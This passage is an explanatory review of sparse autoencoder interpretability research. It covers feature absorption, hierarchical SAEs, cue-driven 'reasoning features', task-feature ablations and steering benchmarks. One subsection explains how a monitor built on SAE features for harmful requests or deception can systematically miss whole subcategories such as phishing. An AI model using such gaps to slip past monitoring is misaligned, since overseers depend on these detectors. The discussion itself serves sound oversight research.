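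Adding features also can't fix every mismatch between features and human concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of inputs, and distinguish covering the set from also excluding everything outside it. In a standard SAE, a feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If a group of features all fire on two activations, they also all fire on any activation on the straight line between those two. So if the activation for Tunis lay between those for Rome and Madrid, no group of features could, by all firing together, pick out the European capitals and exclude Tunis. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting doesn't always work, especially for separating a narrow concept from the rest of a broader one.

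### SAEs that learn concepts at several levels

Some researchers have changed the training objective to discourage gaps. Matryoshka SAEs nest a small dictionary inside a larger one, often with several levels. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without help from the features outside it (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

In the Paris example, suppose the inner dictionary contains the capital feature and only the outer one contains the Paris feature. If the capital feature does not fire on Paris, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1, because only p is missing. A gap therefore adds 1 to the loss on every mention of Paris and subtracts only λ, the penalty for one active feature. If λ is below 1 and the errors of the two dictionaries count equally, the gap no longer lowers the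 total loss.

In a test on artificial data with general and specific concepts, an ordinary SAE absorbed the general feature, but a Matryoshka SAE did not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises results for Gemma 2 2B from SAEBench, a set of standard tests. Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs and fewer combined features, with competitive reconstruction. Their performance held steady or improved as the dictionary grew. But a detector found in one Matryoshka SAE might be missing from another, because the design does not guarantee that the same useful features appear in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

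Features can still miss cases when absorption is reduced. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also declines with width. Among seven SAE designs with about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka had the lowest average sensitivity, at 0.78. All seven scored about 0.98 once the researchers excluded features that failed on their own shortened snippets. The low figure may therefore reflect a dependence on longer context more than gaps in what the features detect, and Tian and colleagues consider their data too noisy for strong claims about differences between designs. Still, the decline with width suggests that absorption is not the only reason features miss similar texts.

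*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Training assigns features to parents, and a feature with a parent can fire only when its parent fires. If "Paris" is a child of "capital city", the capital feature fires whenever the Paris feature does. But each feature has only one parent, so if training places "Paris" under "French cities" instead, the capital feature could still fail to fire on Paris.

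Cao and colleagues compared Tree SAEs with other designs on GPT-2 Small, mostly using about 24,000 features. Tree SAEs had about as much absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had less than an ordinary SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active. Tree SAEs reconstructed the activations better than both other designs but combined separate concepts slightly more often than Matryoshka SAEs. With about 6,000 features, Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka SAEs, but this difference mostly disappeared at 49,000.

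Tree SAEs also learned substantially more genuine pairs of general and specific features than the other designs did. Cao and colleagues counted a pair as genuine only if the features fired together and both features' directions were among the five closest to a probe for the specific concept. They added the second condition because features with unrelated meanings can fire together. In one Tree SAE, for example, a feature for times and days was active, though only weakly, whenever a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. A drawback of the rigid tree structure is that more of the features never fire.

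### Using a feature as a monitor

Missed cases matter most when someone uses a feature to monitor for something, such as harmful requests. Suppose a general feature for harmful requests fires on 900 out of 1,000, a sensitivity of 90%, and the 100 it misses are all phishing attempts, on which a more specific feature fires. If the misses were random, the general feature would miss five phishing attempts in a row only once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵), but because they are systematic, it misses all five every time. For this reason, Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on single features to track behaviour such as bias or deception.

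Adding the phishing feature to the monitor, so that either feature can raise an alarm, would close this gap, but it is hard to know which features to add. Absorbing features point partly in the general feature's direction, but in most of the cases Chanin and colleagues found, their cosine similarity with the probe was only about 0.05 to 0.15. A search by similarity could therefore return many irrelevant features. Specific features can also cause false alarms. For example, a phishing feature may fire on a training course about avoiding scams.

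A probe avoids the gap because it reads the model's activations directly. In the Paris example, a probe along c gives 1 on both Lima and Paris, whichever SAE someone trains. But building a probe requires labelled examples and knowing in advance what to look for. An SAE feature can help researchers find the first examples, provided they also search for cases where the feature does not activate.

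## Tests that separate an ability from its surface cues

A monitor can also fail because its feature fires on words that accompany the behaviour. When a language model writes out its working on a maths problem, the text is full of phrases like "First, I need to" and "Wait". A feature that fires on those phrases will fire on much of the working, and someone reading its top passages could label it "reasoning". That label would be too broad, because the feature tracks phrases rather than the ability to reason. Labelling a capital-city feature "Paris" is the opposite error, because that label is too narrow.

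In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove such labels wrong. They call something a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- It fires reliably on reasoning in many domains, and much less on other text.
- It does not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases like "therefore".
- It keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

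Their definition of reasoning includes logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberate planning.

### Choosing the candidates

Many studies of reasoning features start by comparing two collections of text, and Ma, Liang and colleagues did the same. On one side they put chains of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, either for hard maths problems or for general questions. On the other side they put ordinary text from the Pile. They took 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

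d = (average on reasoning texts − average on other texts) / pooled standard deviation

A feature whose activation averages 6 on reasoning text and 4 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, has a Cohen's d of 0.8. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, the researchers kept the 100 features with the highest d.

Those features were not very good at recognising reasoning. The average d of each hundred was between 0.68 and 1.04, which leaves a lot of overlap between the two kinds of text. In one configuration, the researchers ranked features by how often a reasoning text activates them more than an ordinary text does. For the top hundred, this happened about 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The features selected also depended on the collection of texts. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the hundred features selected on maths were also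 selected on general questions at the same layer, although a feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on both.

### Injecting words into ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues tested the second criterion by finding the tokens and short phrases on which each feature was most active, then inserting a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or replacing random words. For each method, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones. They then classified each feature by its strongest result across the eight methods. The table gives the share of features in each class for the 14 main configurations.

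| Effect of injection | Cohen's d | Average share of features | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 26% | 10–55% |

Injection therefore had at least a small effect on 45 to 90% of the candidates. Across all 22 configurations, which add three more models and two other ways of ranking features, the range is 43 to 96%.

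Those ranges include some weak effects. If activations follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that an altered text activates the feature more than an unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a d of 0.8. Saying that a few words set the feature off is fair for the large effects but exaggerates the small ones. The small effects are unlikely to be noise, because with 500 texts in each group, chance would typically move d by only about 0.06, but they could partly come from disturbing the text. Inserting random tokens in the same places would show how much depends on the particular words.

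In one configuration, injecting words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the average of 558 on real reasoning. The medians were further apart, at 69 with injected words and 144 on real reasoning.

A more basic objection to the second criterion is that a cue can be good evidence that reasoning is about to happen. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in one stage of training for the model Olmo-3-7B. The openings that gave the highest accuracy on maths problems also moved the model's internal states closer to its states on reasoning traces. A feature that represents "working-out has started" might therefore fire on an injected "Okay" because the word is evidence of reasoning, even when no reasoning follows. Injection shows that certain words are enough to activate a feature, but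 it can't show that the feature represents only those words. Removing the words while keeping the reasoning helps to test that.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Ma, Liang and colleagues ran such tests on the features that injection barely affected. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and the passages that activated it most strongly, and prompted it to generate a hypothesis about what the feature detects. The model then wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that fits the hypothesis but contains no reasoning, and paraphrases of top reasoning passages that keep the content but change the style.

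A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning collection. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it activated the feature at less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three false positives and three false negatives. It then classified the feature.

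None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations passed as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini gave 236 of these verdicts with high confidence. None passed in the 126 tests from the other eight configurations either. One feature detected the phrase "First, I need to" and fired on passages about coring an apple and about someone catching their breath after running from the subway.

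The rule for failing a feature is strict because it depends on whether errors exist, not on how common they are. Suppose a fairly good detector is wrong on 10% of the candidates of each kind, independently. Ten rounds give 50 candidates of each kind, so the detector has about a 79% chance of making at least three errors of each kind and failing.

Ma, Liang and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and for 115 of them Gemini found three errors of each kind within two rounds. If a feature had an error rate of 10%, that would happen only about once in 200 attempts, which suggests that these features had much higher error rates. But Gemini was deliberately looking for weak points, so its success rate doesn't measure how often the features are wrong on ordinary text.

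Some of the published counterexamples are also debatable. One supposed false positive describes checking whether a car's tyres need air by finding the recommended pressure and working out which tyre looks low. This is simple practical planning, which counts as reasoning under the study's own definition. Conversely, some paraphrases dropped the deliberation and kept only its conclusions, such as a list of ways machine learning helps healthcare, so a feature that ignores them may be behaving correctly. Many other examples are clear, but people who could not see the activations should have checked which texts contained reasoning. The researchers also don't report running the procedure on a feature already known to be genuine, so it is hard to tell whether any feature could have passed.

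### Why sparsity could favour a cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cues. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that is the same in every text, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, and b is its strength. All the directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary already contains every one of them. The SAE picks activations z₁ to z_k that minimise

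‖h − (z₁v₁ + … + z_k v_k)‖² + λ × (|z₁| + … + |z_k|)

The best solution moves each component of h towards zero by λ/2, and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue has all its strength in one component, so it keeps a − λ/2. The varying part has k − 1 components with a typical size of b/√(k − 1). As the number of directions grows, each component shrinks until most of them are too small to survive. The theorem gives an upper limit on what remains:

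average squared size of the surviving part ≤ b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

and φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u. Let a and b both be 1 and λ be 0.4. The cue then keeps 0.8 of its strength, or 64% of its squared size. Working out the exact average for the varying part, it keeps 50% if it covers 4 directions, 15% if it covers 25, and 1.2% if it covers 100. A similar limit holds for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

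This problem differs from absorption because the SAE loses information that no single direction carries strongly enough to offset the sparsity penalty.

The result depends on every text using all 100 directions at once. If each text instead used only one direction at full strength, one text might retract an earlier step, for example, and another might split the problem into cases. The single active component would have size 1 and shrink to 0.8, so it would be preserved as well as the cue. An SAE could then learn a separate feature for each kind of step and none for reasoning as a whole.

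Calling v₁ a cue is also an assumption. If the model had one stable direction for "reasoning is under way", by the same calculation an SAE would tend to keep it. The theorem shows how an SAE could learn the cue and miss the ability, but not whether that happened in a real model. The researchers call the analysis stylised and limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They accept that reasoning may be spread over many features or mixed with cues in a single feature.

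### Features that change how a model reasons

Researchers who report reasoning features rely mainly on the effects of amplifying them. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, deliberately started from cues. They picked ten words typical of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, then looked for features active within a few tokens of those words in a smaller model trained to reason in the same way. They judged that 46 of the top 200 features fitted uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

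Amplifying one of these features, the best of those tested, raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems. Amplifying another feature made the model's working on a different maths test 20.5% longer.

Ma, Liang and colleagues object that a feature for a surface cue could also improve a model's accuracy. They cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who substantially improved a model's accuracy on reasoning problems by replacing the marker that ends its thinking with "wait". A feature that only makes the model write "wait" might help for the same reason, since the model can already continue its reasoning from that word.

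Their own steering experiment provides little evidence about whether the features encode whole tasks. They amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. They describe the steering results as minimal changes or degradations. With four options per question, 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steering had probably damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer. The two groups also steered different models, so their results don't conflict.

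Galichin and colleagues have better evidence from comparing SAEs before and after the model learned to reason. An SAE trained on the original model and ordinary text contained none of the 46 features. After further training on reasoning text, still with the original model, it contained 4% of them. Switching to the reasoning model as well raised the share to 60%. A simple detector for "wait" should have appeared once the SAE was trained on text full of that word, so most of these features seem to depend on something that changed in the model. But a feature counted as present only if its direction closely matched one in the other SAE, and the researchers acknowledge that the same feature could have been there in a different direction.

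Selecting features by their causal effect doesn't remove surface cues either. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, ranked 32,768 features by how much each one raises or lowers the probability of "wait". Amplifying many of the features that raise it made the model repeat "wait", and the researchers suspect that these features only contribute to producing the word. Steering with some of the features that lower the probability had other effects, such as making the model return to its initial approach or express uncertainty. These examples all come from a single problem. On 100 other problems, amplifying three of the features that lower the probability made the answers longer and left accuracy between 79% and 84%, compared with 81% without steering.

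*Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes two uses of "wait". The first comes before a jump in the probability of the answer, when the model is still rethinking, and the second comes after it, when the model is checking or summarising. A feature for the word should fire on both, while a feature for reconsidering a plan should fire more on the first. Comparing the two would hold the cue constant while changing what the model is doing. This would be useful because cues dominate the tokens on which reasoning features are most active. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that these tokens overlap substantially across model families and that structural markers become more dominant in late layers.

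A feature can affect a model's output and still fail a cue test. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that reasoning-associated features can change a model's strategy, even though cue tests cast doubt on the "reasoning" label.

### Looking at more than one token

If reasoning is spread over several features or tokens, testing features one at a time will miss it. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein moved a small set of features from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one, which raised the log-probability of the answer. This suggests that the set affects the answer, but it doesn't establish what any one feature represents. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) instead gives each reasoning step a single set of feature activations, so that features can represent how the step advances the argument.

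In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs on single tokens and others on the average activation over 32 to 512 tokens. For each of five kinds of reasoning, they chose one feature per SAE and set its cutoff so that it fired on at most 5% of 208 unrelated documents. They fixed the features and cutoffs before testing them on 100 new passages. To separate the reasoning from its wording, they also had a model write two new versions of each passage. One kept the reasoning but avoided its usual words, and the other kept those words but removed the reasoning.

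For backtracking (revising a plan after meeting an obstacle), the best averaged SAE detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. The comparison somewhat favours the averaged SAEs, because the researchers removed or kept the words that activated the token-level features.

The combined results are also less impressive than the 66%. The main score averages how often a feature detects reasoning without cues and how often it ignores cues without reasoning. A feature that never fires gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so it scores 50%. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and one of the averaged designs scored between 59.2% and 64.0% across three settings. Averaging seems to help, but the averaged features are still far from reliable detectors of reasoning.

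### What carries over to task detectors

Kharlapenko and colleagues found their task detectors partly by searching for features that affect the model's answers to prompts that all have the same format. A feature for a phrase that is common in one collection of text would have had no advantage in that search. But features that only promote "wait" also have a causal effect, so the search doesn't rule out surface cues.

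A simple task may also be easier for an SAE to represent than reasoning. Naming capitals is the same task on every line of a prompt, so the model could represent it along one stable direction. In the equation h = a·v₁ + b·g, that direction would behave like v₁, and the penalty would not remove it. The countries change from line to line, but only one appears at a time, so they resemble the case where a single component is active at full strength. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an SAE to lose the task, the individual countries or a signal that a country and capital match.

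Token injection needs a small change to be useful here. The words that most activate a capital detector are probably names of capitals, so inserting "Paris" into a recipe may well activate it. Under the reasoning study's rule, the feature would then be classified as token-driven. That would count against a detector for the whole task, but it wouldn't distinguish a feature for Paris from a feature for all capitals. To distinguish them, the test can insert capitals that were held out when the most activating words were chosen.

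### A proposed test for the capital detector

The test proposed below applies to the layer 11 capital detector in Gemma 1 2B. No one has reported running it, and the tester would set every number before starting.

One test could use 120 capitals that Gemma names correctly after ten examples, excluding those, such as Singapore, that share their country's name. Eighty would be for setting up the test and 40 for the test itself. Each of the 40 would be paired with another city in the same country, matched as closely as possible on how often web text mentions it.

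The test would place the 40 capitals in five contexts: beside the right country in a list of capitals, beside the wrong country in such a list, in a list of landmarks, in a travel article, and after the words "the capital". It would also place the 40 other cities in a list of capitals and in a travel article, and 40 random words after arrows. Five wordings of each of these eight contexts would give 8 × 40 × 5 = 1,600 inputs. The wrong pairs should swap capitals between neighbouring countries, so that the right and wrong lists contain the same words.

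The feature counts as "on" if its activation at the end of the name is at least a quarter of its median activation on correct pairs from the set-up capitals. If it is on for more than 10 of 1,000 tokens from web text without place names, the cutoff is raised until it is on for 10 or fewer. A word counts as detected in a context if the feature is on in at least three of the five wordings. The feature "fires" in a context if it detects at least 32 of the 40 words, and "does not fire" if it detects 8 or fewer. Anything in between is undecided. A feature that detected each word with a probability of one half would be classed as firing or not firing in about 1 in 5,500 tests.

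| Result | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| It detects 8 or fewer capitals beside the right country, and the same ones in every other context | Entity |
| It fires on capitals in all five contexts, but not on other cities or random words | Output class |
| It fires on capitals beside the right country, but not in the other four contexts | Relation |
| It fires on capitals in correct pairs and after "the capital", but not in travel articles or lists of landmarks | Task state |
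| It fires on other cities in a list of capitals, but not in travel articles or on random words | Task state |
| It fires on random words after arrows | Surface cue |

The detector already fires on capitals in text that names no country, so the strict relation result is unlikely. A matching country might still strengthen the response. To check this, one can count the capitals whose average activation is higher beside the right country than beside the wrong one. If there were no difference, a count of 30 or more out of 40 capitals would occur about once in 900 tests. A feature that passes this check and also fires in all five contexts is a capital-city feature whose response is stronger when the country matches.

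Three controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- Train a linear probe on the set-up capitals to distinguish right pairs from wrong ones, using activations from the same layer. If it is correct on at least 80% of the test pairs, the information is available there, and a detector that doesn't respond to it is ignoring it. If the probe fails, the layer may simply lack the information.
- Insert the three words that most activate the feature, excluding place names, into 40 passages that mention no places. Insert three random words into copies of the same passages. If the feature fires only on the chosen words, that favours a surface cue that the arrow test missed.
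- List any capital that the feature detects in no context, and apply the same 80% and 20% limits to the rest. Absorption could explain such a gap, so it isn't evidence about context. This doesn't apply if the feature detects 8 or fewer capitals in correct pairs, which is the result that favours the entity reading.

The task-state reading also requires the model to use the feature. One can test this by removing the feature's contribution from the examples in a prompt and asking the model for the capitals of the 40 test countries. The probability of the right answer should fall for at least 30 countries, and by more than it does after removing an equally active feature unrelated to capitals.

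Finally, a language model can look for counterexamples to whichever reading best fits the earlier results. It would write 50 passages on which the feature should fire according to that reading, and 50 on which it should not. Two people who can't see the activations would replace any passage that doesn't fit its description. If the feature's activity contradicts the prediction on more than 10 passages in either group, the reading needs revising, and the tester should check the revised version on capitals that the first test did not use.

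## What removing or amplifying task features does, and the cost of a narrow label

When Kharlapenko and colleagues steered Gemma 1 2B with single execution features, most improved only one task. But an average improvement can't show whether a feature has the same effect on every prompt. Removing a feature for naming capitals might always lower the scores of the same words, or it might lower the score of "Paris" on one prompt and "Lima" on another.

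Hoang and colleagues studied this difference in Gemma 2 2B, using two terms from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer records where to find one. A value-like feature represents fixed information, such as a city being in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. A capital detector is value-like on the output-class reading, because "this is a capital" means the same in any prompt. It is closer to pointer-like on the task-state reading, since the correct capital depends on the query.

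### Features that are active throughout a task

The study used five tasks:

- In Literal Sequence Copying, a string of random words appears twice, and the model gives the word that followed it the first time.
- In Word Content, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words ("produce" and "smell" might mean "find"), and the model gives the label for a set hidden among other words.
- In PrOntoQA, the model completes rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
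- In Token Translation, the model translates a word after seeing a few translated examples.
- In RAVEL, the model names the country that a city is in.

Hoang and colleagues treat the copying, Word Content and PrOntoQA tasks as pointer-like because the model can do them only by using the prompt. RAVEL depends on facts learned in training, and translation depends on both the prompt and learned facts.

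For each task except RAVEL, they built 50,000 prompts in 1,000 families. The prompts in each family shared a template, examples or rules. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly. At the last token before the answer, a feature had to be active on at least 90% of all prompts and, in at least 90% of families, on at least 90% of the family's prompts. These thresholds excluded features for only one word or one rule.

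They applied this rule to three SAEs with about 65,000 features each: a ReLU SAE, which only sets negative values to zero; a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features; and a Matryoshka SAE. Between 4 and 78 features passed for each combination of task and SAE, for a total of 239, counting a feature once for each task it passed.

The RAVEL search was for features that control which country the model assigns to a city. Copying these features' activations from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model answer "Japan" without changing its answers about other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris. The search selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features per SAE.

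Some features passed the test for several tasks. For each pair of tasks, Hoang and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets. Overlap was highest, at 0.40, for copying and Word Content in the TopK SAE. Those sets have five and nine features, so they must share four (4/10). In the ReLU SAE, no pair exceeded 0.13.

None of the features for the other four tasks was in the RAVEL set. This is unlikely to be due to chance, at least for the ReLU SAE. Its RAVEL set contains about a fifth of the dictionary, so by chance it would include about 15 of the 78 PrOntoQA features. But the selection methods alone could produce the separation. Copying an activation from the Tokyo prompt can change the answer only if the activation differs between cities, whereas the 90% rule favours features that are active whatever the answer is.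 Hoang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the features they selected and don't extend it to the whole dictionary.

They then removed each set of features at the last token, leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place. As controls, they removed 20 other sets of the same size, with similar activation frequency and strength. The table shows accuracy after removal, with the control average in brackets. Accuracy before removal was 100%, because the test used only prompts the model had answered correctly.

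| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word Content | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing just nine features from the TopK SAE cut accuracy on Word Content to 18.4%. The controls can only approximately match the removed features in activity, because the 90% rule had already taken the most consistently active features. Even so, a small difference in activity is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The results apply to whole sets, so some features in a set may do nothing.

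### Constant activity and the prompt format

A feature that is active on 90% of a task's prompts might be responding to their format. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the features specific to one task may reflect its formatting or type of answer. The same could be true of features shared between tasks. Copying and Word Content prompts both contain long runs of unrelated words, so a feature that detects such lists could be active on nearly all of them. Translation and PrOntoQA prompts both end with a colon, which a shared feature could also detect. The selection rule also sets no limit on activity outside the task, so a feature that is active on almost any text would meet the rule for every task.

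The ablations don't rule this out, because the model may need a signal that the text after a colon should be an answer.

A better test would keep the format and remove the task. In a copying prompt, one could change the final string so that it no longer matches anything earlier, leaving a list of random words with nothing to copy. A feature that stayed equally active would be responding to the list. One could also keep the copying and change the format, for example by repeating an unusual phrase in ordinary prose. A feature that was active there but inactive in the altered list would be a much better candidate for a copying feature.

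### How the effect changes between prompts

Hoang and colleagues next compared each feature's effects across up to 64 prompts. For each prompt, they calculated

Δ = (scores of all possible next tokens without the feature) − (scores with it)

Both runs used the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, so the reconstruction error can't account for the difference. They scaled every Δ to length 1, giving directions v₁ to v_n, and measured how well the directions agree:

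agreement = the average of v_i · v_k over all pairs of different prompts

An agreement of 1 means that removing the feature always changes the scores in the same direction. To count as having one stable direction, a feature had to have an agreement of at least 0.80 and meet other conditions. Among the other features, the researchers looked for looser patterns, such as effects that point either way along one line or stay within a few dimensions.

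Of the 239 features, only three had one stable direction, and another three had effects within a few dimensions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, spread over many dimensions. The other 159 didn't fit any of these patterns well enough for a label, so they shouldn't be counted as diffuse.

A feature can serve a whole task and still have diffuse effects. Suppose removing a copying feature lowers the score of the right answer by 1 and changes nothing else. If every prompt has a different answer, the effects on any two prompts are perpendicular, so the agreement is 0. With 64 prompts, eight dimensions cover only 8/64 = 12.5% of the variation, below the 90% that Hoang and colleagues require for a low-dimensional pattern. Removing a feature that only promotes "Paris" would lower the same score every time, giving an agreement of 1.

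A feature for "a capital fits here" could fall anywhere between these extremes. Suppose removing it lowers the scores of 100 capitals by 1 each, and the score of the right capital by a further e. For two prompts with different answers, the agreement is

(100 + 2e) / (100 + 2e + e²)

If e is 0, the feature promotes all capitals equally and the agreement is 1. The agreement falls to 0.81 when e is 5 and 0.55 when e is 10. So a feature can serve the whole task and still have a stable direction, provided it promotes the output class and other parts of the model select the capital. Diffuse effects would suggest that the feature helps select the particular answer.

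A feature could also look diffuse because it barely matters and its effects are mostly incidental. Scaling every Δ to length 1 hides this by giving a negligible effect as much weight as a large one, and the joint ablations don't show which features matter individually. Comparing the agreement for selected features with that for the control features would help to separate the two explanations.

The results for facts also make a stable direction less useful as a sign of a value-like feature. Only 25 of the 10,632 RAVEL features with enough usable prompts (0.2%) had a stable direction, a smaller share than among the pointer-like features (1.3%). The two groups differ more in how often their effects stay within a few dimensions, which was true of 14 to 36% of the RAVEL features, depending on the SAE, and about 1% of the pointer-like ones. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France"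 feature might raise the scores of other countries in one sentence and change the scores of languages in another.

These measurements don't directly apply to task-detection features, because all 239 features were active just before the answer, where Kharlapenko and colleagues' execution features fire and their detectors do not. Testing the layer 11 capital detector in the same way would require removing it from the capitals in the examples and measuring the change in scores at the next arrow.

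### Steering with a feature chosen by its label

People who want to steer a model towards a concept usually search for a feature whose label matches it. That search can return a feature that activates on text about the concept but doesn't make the model write about it.

Arad and colleagues call features that mainly reflect the model's input "input features", and features that clearly affect its output "output features". Their feature for "primary", which made the model repeat "school", is an input feature. An output feature for "hair" worked much better. With this feature at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. When the strength was too high, the model only repeated "hair".

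A few features score highly for both roles, and their labels can be misleading in another way. Amplifying a feature whose direction most strongly promotes "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. A feature for "mission" produced "statement". "Lenses" and "statement" often follow the words that activate these features, so the model again behaved as if it had just read one of those activating words. Similarly, amplifying a capital detector labelled "Paris" might make the model write whatever tends to follow the name of a capital, instead of "Paris".

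*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that simple methods outperform SAEs. It pairs each feature with a concept, and a language model gives the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, reading fluently and following the user's instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the final score 0.

Arad and colleagues argued that the SAEs did badly partly because of how the benchmark chose features. They reran the test on Gemma 2 9B, excluding features that had little effect on the output. The table shows the scores for two layers. LoRA is a light fine-tuning method. "Difference in means" adds the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept.

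| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without exclusions | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered result with the original one. Their unfiltered rerun also scored higher than the original, perhaps because it used different instructions or the judge's ratings vary. Compared with the rerun, filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the original scores for the other methods cover the full set. Choosing features by their output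 clearly helps, but these comparisons make the remaining gap with the other methods look smaller than it is.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's performance on the benchmark by selecting and labelling features with a supervised procedure. When they used only the procedure's interpretability parts, the chosen features were still surprisingly good at producing what their labels described. Bad labels may therefore cause some steering failures, and better labels could help without testing each feature's output separately.

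Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, studied the same problem across whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and gave each an interpretability score, for how well labels predict where its features fire, and a steering score. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that of any two SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs but disappeared among those with the most features active at once.

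They then selected features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, while selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score raised it to 0.233. Wang and colleagues report that the correlation with interpretability vanishes after this selection (−0.07). However, this is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering, not the steering score itself. It shows that SAEs with more interpretable features don't gain more from the selection, but they could still be better at steering afterwards. The study also compares averages for whole SAEs, so it can't show that a particular feature with an accurate label will steer badly.

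A narrow label can also lead someone to use too few features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so adding related features produced by splitting can improve the result. For the profession task, this would mean steering with the journalist feature and features for other professions.

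### The "cryptographic keys" feature

In circuit analysis, a misleading label can lead to a plausible explanation of something the feature doesn't cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe nearly making this mistake in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification because the model must name the person who receives something. The model was right 79.7% of the time.

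To find features linked to failure, Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged each layer 8 feature's activation over the last three tokens of every prompt. They then compared the 61 failures with the 239 successes. Feature 17,491 differed most, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Neuronpedia labels it a feature for cryptographic keys, and one of its automatic labels scored 96 out of 100.

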